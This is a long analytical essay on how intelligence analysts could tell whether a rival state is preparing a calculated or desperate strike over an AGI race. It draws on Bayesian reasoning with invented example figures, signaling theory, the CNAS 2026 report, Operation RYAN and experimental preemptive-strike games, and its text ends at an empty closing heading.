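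Whether an event counts as a change depends on what the analyst already believed. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, describes Chinese AI as a single state-directed project and traces official interest in general AI to a 2017 government plan. CNAS finds a "messy and still-developing mix" in which AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. If Beijing took over a leading laboratory, readers who accept CNAS's account would see a sharp break from what they thought was existing policy, while Johnson's readers would see that policy continuing. Both groups should agree that a Chinese planning document mentioning AGI is nothing new.

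Intrusions are ambiguous because a hacker who can copy a system can often damage it too. A useful clue is how much a spy could learn from the target. In February 2024, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had entered the networks of American utilities and transport systems to disrupt them in a crisis. They based this partly on the choice of targets, which had little intelligence value. By the same reasoning, a hacker who steals a laboratory's model weights is probably a spy, while one who gains control of a data centre's cooling system and takes nothing is more worrying.

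### Capability and intent

The quantities in the strike rule help sort these signs. Some show B raising *p*, the chance that a strike works, or lowering *K*, its cost, as when B's hackers get into a power plant or its government stockpiles chips against a future embargo. Satellites, network monitoring and trade statistics can reveal much of this. Other signs concern what B's leaders believe about *q*, the chance that A will attack or dominate them, and *L*, what they would lose if A did. Evidence of those beliefs comes mainly from speeches, intercepted messages and informants.

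A calculated first move depends mainly on *p* and *K*, so an intelligence service that watches capabilities has a fair chance of detecting it in advance. But analysts who rely on capabilities will tend to miss a desperate first move, because it may give no such warning. B's leaders could become convinced that A means to subjugate them and decide to strike with weapons they have had for years, without moving anything a satellite would detect.

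B's progress in AI is a separate kind of capability. It shows how close B is to AGI, not whether B can or will attack. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that the only constraints on the AI races are financial and physical, which suggests counting money, chips and electricity to measure this progress. But counting large data centres could miss other routes to AGI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China’s Embodied AI*, report that China is developing AI in robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

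A's progress in AI may be a better warning of an attack by B than B's own progress is. Burdette and Demelash expect attacks when leaders foresee a fast and lasting shift in power, so B should grow more alarmed as A's laboratories report advances. An analyst in A who follows only foreign events would miss the domestic announcement most likely to frighten B.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade or invasion would damage American AI without an attack on American territory. Taiwan is also where China and the United States are most likely to fight for reasons unrelated to AI, so almost any Chinese activity nearby has at least two possible explanations.

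Two items from 2026 describe increased Chinese military activity around Taiwan, but neither links it to AI. The USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reported in March that China had escalated its drone operations against Taiwan and was testing its ability to deceive. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update* (2026) summarises a Japanese defence white paper, published in August, according to which China has intensified its military activities around the island and might use its coast guard to blockade it.

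Timing and targets could help separate the explanations. China held very large exercises in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taipei, and in May 2024, days after Taiwan inaugurated a new president. A large exercise would be more suspicious if it followed an American AI breakthrough and nothing unusual had happened in Taiwanese politics. A coast guard that stopped chip shipments but let other cargo through would also be more suspicious.

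The speed at which B expects AI to progress also affects whether it would favour a blockade or sabotage. A blockade would cut off new chips, but American data centres would keep running on the chips they have. B therefore has little to gain from a blockade, and more from sabotage, if it fears a breakthrough within months. A blockade makes much more sense if B fears a widening lead over several years.

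### Telling calculation from desperation

The two motives should produce different behaviour. A calculating rival would probably prepare quietly, weigh its likely losses and try to surprise its opponent, while a desperate one would probably use fatalistic language, accept poor odds and lose interest in bargaining.

Evidence for this separation is thin. Burdette and Demelash support part of it by including leaders' belief that conflict is inevitable among their variables, but they treat that belief as a cause of war and do not claim that outsiders could recognise it in time. Grabo offers a method for judging whether an attack is coming, but not for classifying the attacker's motive.

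Japan in 1941 showed signs of both calculation and fatalism. Its leaders spoke fatalistically in private and accepted poor odds, yet the navy trained for months and crossed the Pacific under radio silence. A government in a weak position needs surprise more than a strong one does, so careful preparation shows that B may be about to act but reveals very little about why. Fatalistic language is better evidence of motive, but leaders usually keep the most revealing statements secret, and they may use public ones to frighten A into concessions.

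Loss of interest in bargaining looks like the most useful sign of desperation, but a calculating rival may also refuse a deal solely because it can't trust the other side to keep its promises. An analyst would have to find out what the rival is refusing. If it turns down a promise but would accept something it can hold or inspect now, it still thinks peace is possible. If it refuses that too, desperation becomes a better explanation.

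B's response to changes in the risks of striking is the sign that fits the strike rule best. The American officials who considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 decided against it when the risks looked too high for the gain. A desperate government would have been much harder to deter. Historians can trace such decisions in archives decades later, but an analyst at the time can see only that no attack has happened.

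### What the CNAS report proposed

These distinctions are hard to apply to real documents such as *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked at the White House under President Obama. The report assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers how China and the United States would then compete.

Neither the executive summary nor any of the nine recommendations mentions a strike. The closest recommendation is to "conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese development of AGI. Others are to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to create diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on their agenda. The summary says that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

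Stokes writes in the body of the report that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins (2026) quotes these passages in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him describing missiles and bombs as a final option that would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

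The Chinese-language site 华侨网 summarised a South China Morning Post story in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), using the title to accuse the think tank of extreme recklessness. According to the summary, the options in the think tank's report include preventive strikes on data centres before China develops AGI. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes added that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence such actions would require.

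The headlines therefore presented an option for study as a recommendation, though the option itself was real. Wilkins, TechRadar and 华侨网 all relied on the same South China Morning Post story, and an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), then repeated the exaggerated version. An analyst who counted each as an independent source would greatly overestimate the evidence.

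Software could make the same mistake faster. According to The Washington Times (2026), Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told senators that the Chinese military sees AI as a way to work out an adversary's intentions. A system that did this by reading the news would have found the strike "proposal" almost everywhere that week.

### How Beijing might read the report

An analyst in Beijing would want to know how close Stokes and CNAS are to the US government. An opinion piece in Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, stresses that Kurt Campbell helped found CNAS and later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. The piece calls it "not unthinkable" that the report's ideas could become official policy. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) promoted the report on 2 September, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington. The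 timing might also look deliberate, but a summit on AI attracts readers, which a think tank wants.

There are good reasons not to treat the report as an indication of American plans. A government preparing a surprise attack would hardly want a former official to discuss it at a public event. 华侨网 concedes that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but complains that such talk poisons the atmosphere. The same think tank had also published a more cautious commentary (CNAS, 2025), which placed military preemption at one extreme of the AGI debate and called for humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

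President Trump's words deserve more weight. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes him as saying on 13 September that "Whoever wins AI wins". It also cites his executive order of November 2025, which compares the American AI effort to the Manhattan Project. These are claims that a decisive advantage is at stake, and they suggest that Washington means to race but not that it means to attack, since a country that expects to win has little reason to attack its rival.

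Stokes attaches a similar condition to his strikes, which would come only if China were about to reach AGI first. 华侨网 cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the United States is months ahead. So the report should not raise Beijing's *q* very much today, but it implies that *q* would jump if a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough. China would therefore have a reason to hide a breakthrough, and American analysts could count the sudden secrecy as a warning.

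The sentence about cyberattacks should worry Beijing more than the one about bombs, because it suggests that at least one former official thinks *K* is low for sabotage. A low *K* makes an attack attractive even to a government that isn't especially frightened.

Chinese commentators disagreed about the American motive. In the headline of 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), an expert says Americans talk of attacking data centres because the United States is getting anxious. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, describes the United States as calculating. According to 世界新聞網's *美智庫提議軍事打擊中國數據中心 胡錫進嗆：應視為宣戰*, he thinks an attack is possible if Washington believes it can succeed and that China will not respond in kind. The CNAS report fits Hu's reading better, because it ranks the options by danger and makes the most dangerous a last resort.

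### How Washington might read the reply

A Global Times article calls talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and says China will not let the "fantasy" succeed, but it doesn't say what China would do. An analyst in Washington would note that the newspaper often takes a harsher line than Chinese diplomats, and that the article also calls for open international cooperation on AI.

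The piece also accuses CNAS of suggesting a "preemptive strike", while 华侨网 and 看看新闻 use the Chinese term for a preventive one. "Preventive" is correct, because Stokes is discussing a future danger. The English wording is, if anything, milder, since a preemptive strike is easier to defend legally. An American who saw only the English version might conclude that Beijing had misunderstood the report, even though the Chinese reports used the correct term.

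Hu is much more specific. He wants China to treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and to hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States. He also suggests putting a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile, which he says would cost a few hundred million yuan. This is alarming because, as Delaney pointed out, Washington might have no way to tell that the warhead was not nuclear, a risk Hu doesn't mention.

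Hu also calls for China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. 世界新聞網 notes that he had made the same demand many times before, so it may not be a response to the CNAS report.

Almost nothing in the reply points to desperation. Hu writes about retaliating if the United States attacks, not about striking first. He says he does not want war and thinks firmness makes a military showdown easier to avoid. He is trying to raise Washington's *K*, which assumes that American leaders are still weighing the harm they would suffer in a conflict. Chinese writers were also still interested in bargaining. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, argues that AI safety should be an important topic in any future high-level talks with the United States.

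But neither Hu nor a newspaper speaks for the Chinese leadership, so their words are weak evidence of what it believes. The government's own conduct is better evidence. In May 2026, Trump and Xi had told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI. If Beijing abandoned that channel or cancelled Xi's planned visit because of the report, an analyst in Washington would have a real indication to record.

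## How much a warning signal proves

How much a sign should change an analyst's mind depends on her estimates of how often she would see it if B were preparing a strike and how often she would see it if B were not. The figures in the following example are invented.

She begins with a 10% estimate that B is preparing a strike, then learns that B has hardened its data centres. She thinks 90% of rivals preparing a strike would do this, but so would 60% of rivals not preparing one, because hardening also protects against terrorists and storms. Out of 1,000 rivals like B, 100 would be preparing a strike, and 90 of those would have hardened their data centres, as would 540 of the other 900. Of the 630 rivals with hardened data centres, 90 would be preparing a strike, so the chance that B is preparing one is about 14%.

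Suppose instead she learns that B's hackers have planted destructive code in the cooling controls of A's data centres. She thinks 50% of rivals preparing a strike would do this, but only 2% of the others. That makes 50 rivals in the dangerous group and 18 in the harmless one, so her estimate rises to 50 in 68, or about 74%.

The ratio between the two percentages, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much each sign should change her estimate that B will strike. It is 1.5 for hardening and 25 for the code. An analyst who considers only how well each sign fits a planned strike would wrongly treat hardening as the stronger evidence, since an attacker is more likely to harden its data centres than to plant code.

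The absence of a sign is also evidence. If B has not hardened its data centres, her estimate falls to under 3%. If A's engineers search for the code and find none, her estimate falls only to about 5%, because half of all attackers would not have planted any.

The 74% estimate depends heavily on the 2% figure, which nobody can measure. Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American utilities suggest that some states plant such code years ahead, in case of a future war. If 10% of rivals with no plan to strike did this, rather than 2%, the estimate would fall to 36%. She should also be careful about adding signs together. Hardened data centres and a stockpile of chips may both follow from one budget decision, in which case they should count roughly as one sign.

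### Separating the two motives

The analyst can use the same test to distinguish a calculated motive from a desperate one. Suppose the initial 10% consists of a 6% chance of a calculated strike and a 4% chance of a desperate one. She thinks 60% of calculating attackers would plant the code, because they prepare patiently, but only 35% of desperate attackers would. She later learns that B has refused an offer to immediately inspect A's laboratories.

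| | No strike | Calculated strike | Desperate strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Chance of planting the code | 2% | 60% | 35% |
| Estimate after finding the code | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Chance of refusing the offer | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Estimate after the refusal | 10% | 41% | 48% |

The code is strong evidence of a coming strike but only modest evidence of the motive. The refusal is better evidence of motive because it makes desperation slightly more likely than calculation. A sign that both kinds of attacker would produce equally often, such as moving fuel towards the front, could be an excellent warning of a strike without making the motive any clearer.

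### Talk, costs and indices

Peaceful and aggressive governments can both announce that they want peace. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk* because a government gives up nothing by making them. Both kinds of government are about equally likely to make them (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so a listener should learn almost nothing from them.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) analyses two ways leaders can make their signals more convincing. They *sink costs* when they pay in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They *tie their hands* when they ensure they will suffer later if they don't follow through, usually by making a public promise that voters will hold them to. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) credits Schelling with this second idea.

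Suppose B threatens to attack unless A halts a training run. Making A halt is worth 50 to a B that would really fight, but only 20 to a B that is bluffing. If mobilising costs 30, only the serious B will do it. Leaders can also signal by tying their hands, which means making a public promise that would hurt them to break. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, since the promise does them no harm if the threat works, but this also creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic against bluffing fails in some real cases.

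One reason may be that mobilising also improves a state's chance of winning if war comes, as Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. When he includes this effect in a model, bluffing becomes possible. Seeing B's troops move gives an analyst better evidence than a speech would, but she can't rule out a bluff.

Peaceful intentions are harder to signal. Suppose being trusted is worth 20 to a peaceful B and 50 to a B that is planning a surprise attack. If either would lose 30 by making a friendly gesture, only the aggressor will make it. A gesture can reassure A only if an aggressor would lose more by making it than a peaceful government would. For example, B could help A remove B's own hackers from A's power grid, and B would lose little by doing so unless it meant to use that access. Patell and Guest explain that a leading state that promises restraint faces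 the same difficulty.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has a meaning that both sides understand, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that the observer believes is tied to what a state can or will do, such as the electricity its data centres use. Indices are harder to fake, but a government that knows which ones its rival is watching has a reason to fake them.

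In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply the idea of costly signals to AI. They class a public commitment to test AI models as tying hands, and heavy spending on test facilities as a sunk cost. They also discuss *installment costs*, which a government bears over time, for example by accepting continuing checks on how its data centres use chips. *Reducible costs* are ones a sender bears at the start but may recover later, such as investment in models that people can interpret.

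CSET's case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of language models. The last treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT's release as a costly signal of restraint. The delay probably lost Anthropic customers, but a company with an unfinished product would also have waited, so the delay is weaker evidence of restraint than its cost suggests. CSET also warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that a signal's meaning can change over time, especially when people have bad incentives to send it.

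American policy in June 2026 would have been difficult for an analyst in Beijing to interpret. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an executive order on 2 June that asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. Lobbyists had reportedly got this reduced from 90 days. Three days later, a directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Neither the order's apparent caution nor the directive's apparent military ambition is strong evidence about American intentions towards China, because lobbying explains part of the order and some experts attribute the directive to a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

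### What leaders and intelligence services look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how officials judged an adversary's long-term intentions in three cases. Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

| Case | What leaders mainly relied on | What intelligence services mainly relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The Carter administration and the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions in Africa and Afghanistan; Carter's dealings with Brezhnev | Soviet nuclear forces and the military balance |
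| The second Reagan administration and the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Withdrawal from Afghanistan, domestic reforms and meetings with Gorbachev | Soviet military modernisation and economic strength |
| Britain and Nazi Germany, 1934–39 | German actions in successive crises; Hitler's personal assurances | The pace of German rearmament |

Leaders gave great weight to vivid personal experience, even when it involved assurances that an insincere leader could easily give. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that "here was a man who could be relied upon". By the spring of 1988, Reagan had changed his view of Soviet aims, partly because he liked Gorbachev. American intelligence estimates did not change in the same way until mid-1989.

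Leaders also drew opposite conclusions from the same costly act. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan convinced Carter that Moscow was expansionist, partly because he felt Brezhnev had betrayed the understanding they had reached six months earlier. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an aberration. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, didn't think the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan showed that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. He thought the same of a treaty in which he considered the Soviet terms very generous. In effect he treated every concession as equally likely whether or not Moscow was still aggressive, a likelihood ratio of 1, so no concession could change his mind.

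Yarhi-Milo calls this pattern *selective attention*. Leaders notice evidence that is vivid and fits their theories, while agencies notice what they are equipped to count. The findings are a reason not to assume that a costly signal will affect everyone who sees it in the same way. But she did not try to establish who had judged the adversary correctly, so her study doesn't show which evidence an analyst should prefer. Reagan's personal impressions seem to have been a better guide than the military estimates, but Chamberlain's were disastrous. In all three cases, a democracy was judging a non-democracy, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to Beijing's reading of Washington.

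### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, doubts that better methods would help much in judging a state's intentions. Only a handful of people know its plans for using force, and they have good reasons to hide them, since an aggressor may want to look peaceful and a peaceful state dangerous. Rosato summarised his case in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

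He thinks a state's domestic character is also a poor guide to its intentions, because even a government that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. Its behaviour is not much better as evidence, because great powers rarely disarm enough to prove anything and need weapons that work for both attack and defence. Even if a state could be sure of a rival's present intentions, new leaders might change them.

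*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) responded to Rosato, and two of the respondents had already defended more optimistic views. Andrew Kydd had argued that states can use costly reassurance to build trust. In a passage that Yarhi-Milo quotes, Mark Haas had found that most American leaders accepted Gorbachev's commitment to liberalism as genuine only after he proposed major democratic reforms. Gorbachev met that demanding standard of proof, but Rosato maintained in a 2021 book that even then the two sides mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage.

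Rosato's argument is strongest over long periods. Suppose A is 90% sure that B is peaceful, and there is a 5% chance each year that a peaceful B turns hostile for good. After ten years A can be only 54% sure. But an analyst often has to judge the next six months, over which the same risk hardly matters. She also doesn't need the confidence that Rosato says is unattainable, because a move from 10% to 74% could change what A should do even though it leaves plenty of doubt.

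Rosato uses "conflict" between the United States and China to mean intense competition that might lead to war. But his brief ends by calling great-power conflict in Asia "destiny", and an analyst would find that word alarming in an intercepted cable.

### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

In May 1981 KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Soviet intelligence then began Operation RYAN, named for the Russian initials of "nuclear missile attack". Historians know about it mainly from East German files and from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

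In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a list of warning signs to watch for. Officers were to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours. They were also to watch for mass slaughter of cattle, with the meat going into cold storage, and for increases in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. Most of these signs have a low likelihood ratio. Civil servants, for example, work late for many reasons.

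A long list of indicators also produces false alarms. By the mid-1980s RYAN had 292 indicators. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, an average of about 15 would appear each month with no attack in preparation.

According to Gordievsky, most officers abroad did not believe that an attack was coming, but they supplied alarming information because their superiors in Moscow asked for it. The reports made those superiors more alarmed, so they asked for more. Such reporting can make even a good indicator much less informative. Suppose a sign appears in 50% of cases before an attack and 2% otherwise, and officers also report it in 40% of the cases where it is absent. Headquarters would then receive the report in 70% of cases before an attack and 41% otherwise. With a starting estimate of 10%, the report should raise the estimated probability of an attack only to 16%, compared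 with 74% if officers reported the sign only when it was present.

The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet strength with American strength. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, its operators thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60% of the American level and in serious danger below 40%. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%. This decline could support a fear of being attacked, but it was not evidence that an attack was being prepared.

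In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet planners thought a real attack might begin under cover of an exercise. Because NATO held Able Archer every year, only the unusual features of the 1983 version, such as new message formats, could count as evidence of an attack. Moscow wrongly told its intelligence stations that American bases had gone on alert. Some Soviet nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

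Experts still disagree about how close this came to war. A CIA estimate in May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The 1990 report, declassified in 2015, criticised that conclusion and said the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not think an attack was coming and that RYAN was far from fully working in 1983.

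The aircraft alert shows that part of the Soviet military took the exercise seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership considered striking first, and historians have found no record of an emergency Politburo discussion. But American analysts knew little about the alert at the time, so if Soviet leaders had been close to attacking, Washington might have had little warning.

### What outsiders can see of AI progress

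RYAN's officers could see the windows they were counting, but much of the evidence about AI is on private computers. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this threatens MAIM, because states could sabotage a bid for AI dominance only if they noticed it in time.

Outsiders can see large data centres and track many chip shipments, but they may miss a new algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data. Arnold gives three further reasons why monitoring is difficult:

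- A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it.
- At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, since the agents who monitor a laboratory may also be stealing its work.

His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models. The case is less clear than he suggests, since DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and a technical report on the underlying model in December. Some of the surprise came from officials' inattention to public documents, which is easier to correct than secrecy.

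Outsiders' knowledge of unreleased AI systems depends largely on what developers publish. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page document on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release publicly. A rival's analysts could use the document to study that model's capabilities in detail. It would have been much harder for them to learn about an equally capable model whose developer published nothing.

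Arnold recommends tracking algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, talent and energy as well as chips, and setting clear thresholds for action. He is sceptical of Hendrycks and colleagues' hope that AI-assisted verification will eventually help, because the tools may arrive too late. Tracking more signs would catch more breakthroughs, but RYAN's long list suggests it would also produce more false alarms unless analysts know how often each sign appears for harmless reasons.

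A might raise a false alarm if it sees B stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. A might miss a breakthrough if its spies never hear about a new model design. AI Frontiers describes the risks of both errors as potentially existential, but their relative harm depends on how A responds. Let *M* be the harm from missing a breakthrough, *F* the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *P* the probability that the breakthrough is real. Waiting has an expected harm of *PM*, and acting has an expected harm of (1 − *P*)*F*. Acting is better when *P* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

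Suppose *M* is 100 and acting on a false alarm causes a loss of 1 for extra surveillance, 50 for covert sabotage and 400 for a missile strike. These numbers are invented. Surveillance is then worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is true is above about 1%, sabotage if it is above 33%, and a missile strike if it is above 80%. The formula assumes that acting always works and causes no loss when the alarm is true. That is clearly wrong for missiles, so the real threshold for a strike would be higher.

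Even good monitoring might not justify sabotage. Suppose a breakthrough happens in 5% of quarters, and A's analysts detect 90% of breakthroughs but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. An alarm then has only a 32% chance of being real.

### Checks on the analyst's own bias

The best-known formal check is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists several explanations, compares each piece of evidence with all of them in a table, and tries to disprove explanations instead of confirming a favourite. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method on intelligence analysts in 2019 and found mixed evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent. The method may still be useful for keeping a record,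 but completing the table doesn't make a judgement unbiased.

A simpler check is whether the average of the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the starting estimate. In the opening example, the analyst had a 63% chance of learning that B had hardened its data centres, which would raise her estimate to 14.3%, and a 37% chance of learning that it had not, which would lower it to 2.7%. The weighted average is 10%, her starting estimate. If every possible report would raise her estimate, she has made Weinberger's mistake. Writing down the percentages before the report arrives makes this mistake easier to notice.

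The analyst can also swap the countries' names. If A has hardened its own data centres for reasons she considers innocent, B may have the same reasons, and she should include them when she estimates how often peaceful rivals harden their data centres.

Some errors enter the evidence before it reaches the analyst. Yarhi-Milo found that American agencies used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then inferred intentions from those estimates. An analyst should therefore ask what each estimate already assumes, and whether several reports come from one source. To avoid RYAN's problem, the analyst's managers should ask to be told when a search finds nothing, and treat those reports as useful work.

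Analysts can also feel pressure from their leaders. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled having to allow that Carter, who had met Brezhnev, might understand him better than Turner did. Turner might have been right to defer, but an analyst who records her estimate before a summit can see how much of any later change comes from her leader's impressions.

Attacks are too rare for an analyst to learn from experience whether her 10% estimates are right. She can practise on smaller events, such as whether the rival will end an exercise on schedule or allow a promised inspection, and check whether the outcomes she rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

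## Testing the judgement in games and simulations

Researchers can repeatedly give students, officials or language models a choice similar to the one governments face in a crisis, changing one condition at a time to see how often they attack, which they cannot do with real governments.

### Attacking with nothing to gain

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which neither player can profit from an attack. The two players each hold some money. Either can pay a small sum to destroy a larger part of the other's money, which also stops the other from attacking. If neither attacks, both keep everything.

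When attacking only makes a player poorer, greed gives him no reason to attack, but he might still do so out of fear or spite. Taking away his opponent's ability to attack would show which motive he had, because only a spiteful player would then still attack.

Simunovic and colleagues found that the possibility of an attack alone led a significant proportion of participants to strike first. Whether the opponent belonged to the participant's own group made no difference when the experimenters had created the groups for the study. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 participants and confirmed that fear led to attacks but spite did not.

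Staying passive is the better choice only for a player who trusts the opponent almost completely, though *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on these studies, calls it clearly better. In an invented version of the game, the attacker loses 1 point and the victim loses 10. If *q* is the chance that the opponent will attack, a player who waits loses 10*q* points on average, so striking first is better whenever *q* is above 10%. A player who strikes may therefore be reasoning well.

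The strike rate in this game is a poor guide to how often governments would attack. A player who strikes loses very little, while a government that struck a nuclear-armed rival could lose almost as much as it would if the rival dominated it. The experiments are better evidence that people will attack a stranger they have no quarrel with, at a loss to themselves, because the stranger could attack them.

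Players strike more often when experimenters raise the risk of being attacked, partly because they feel less hopeful. This gives some support to the idea that desperation can motivate a first strike, though losing hope of keeping a small payment is very different from losing hope of national survival.

Governments also decide in groups, which may behave differently from individuals. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) set individuals and three-person groups against each other in every combination, because earlier research had found that belonging to a group activates greed and facing one activates fear. If that also holds for cabinets, experiments on single students may understate both motives.

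But fear doesn't always lead to an attack. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, describes three experiments with groups. In the first, people who faced a possible attack felt intense fear and hope but did not change their behaviour. In the other two, which added punishment or leadership to make the groups more realistic, people felt the same emotions and tended to strike first. An analyst who learns that B's leaders are afraid should also ask how B's institutions affect the way fear shapes their decisions.

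Most of these threats exist only in the laboratory, but Kashihara and Shimizu adapted the game to study how 1,153 Japanese participants reacted to a perceived threat of attack by immigrants. People bring prejudices to that question, as officials do when they think about a foreign rival.

### Fear of other people's malice

Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014) gave players more to lose. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on, and can no longer deactivate the attacker.

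The researchers used four versions of the experiment to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it in each other. Mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

The players were wrong to think their opponents malicious, but they may still have been right to expect an attack, because a frightened opponent can be just as dangerous as a malicious one.

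The first-strike game resembles a disarming attack, after which the victim cannot hit back. Either the United States or China could still retaliate after a cyberattack on one of its data centres, so the game exaggerates the advantage of going first.

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) describes a game in which players earn money over several rounds and can spend some of it on weapons. The better-armed player can pay to strike the other. Players kept the peace better when they were evenly matched, and deterrence was stronger when they could not see each other's weapons. A player who can't see the rival's weapons can't be sure of being better armed, so attacking is risky.

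That is a problem for Kreps's argument that governments would be safer if they could follow one another's progress towards AGI. But she wants transparency to prevent misunderstandings, and the players in this experiment had little to misunderstand because they knew the rules of the contest and what a strike would do.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) is the experiment closest to the calculated motive, and it tests the commitment problem directly. A rising player makes an offer to a declining player, who can accept it or fight. This happens twice, and the rising player's chance of winning a fight increases between the two stages. The declining player therefore has reason to fear a worse bargain later, but not a surprise attack.

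The results largely fit the theory. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller, and fewer when the rising player could commit in advance. For some opening offers, a high cost of fighting almost eliminated such wars.

Communication and repeated play also reduced the number of wars. The effect of communication is harder to explain if players only calculate, because a rising player can break any promise it makes. Perhaps the declining players expected people to keep their word more often than states do.

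Resentment may explain some of the fighting. In simpler bargaining experiments, people often reject an offer they find insulting even though rejecting it costs them money. A declining player who fights after a stingy first offer may be punishing the rising player rather than calculating next year's odds. Having a computer generate the offers could test this, since people are less likely to take offence at a machine.

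The players also knew the exact odds of winning and the size of the shift. A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project would know neither. The experiment therefore shows what people do once they accept that they are declining, but not what would convince Beijing or Washington that it is declining.

### Experts around a table

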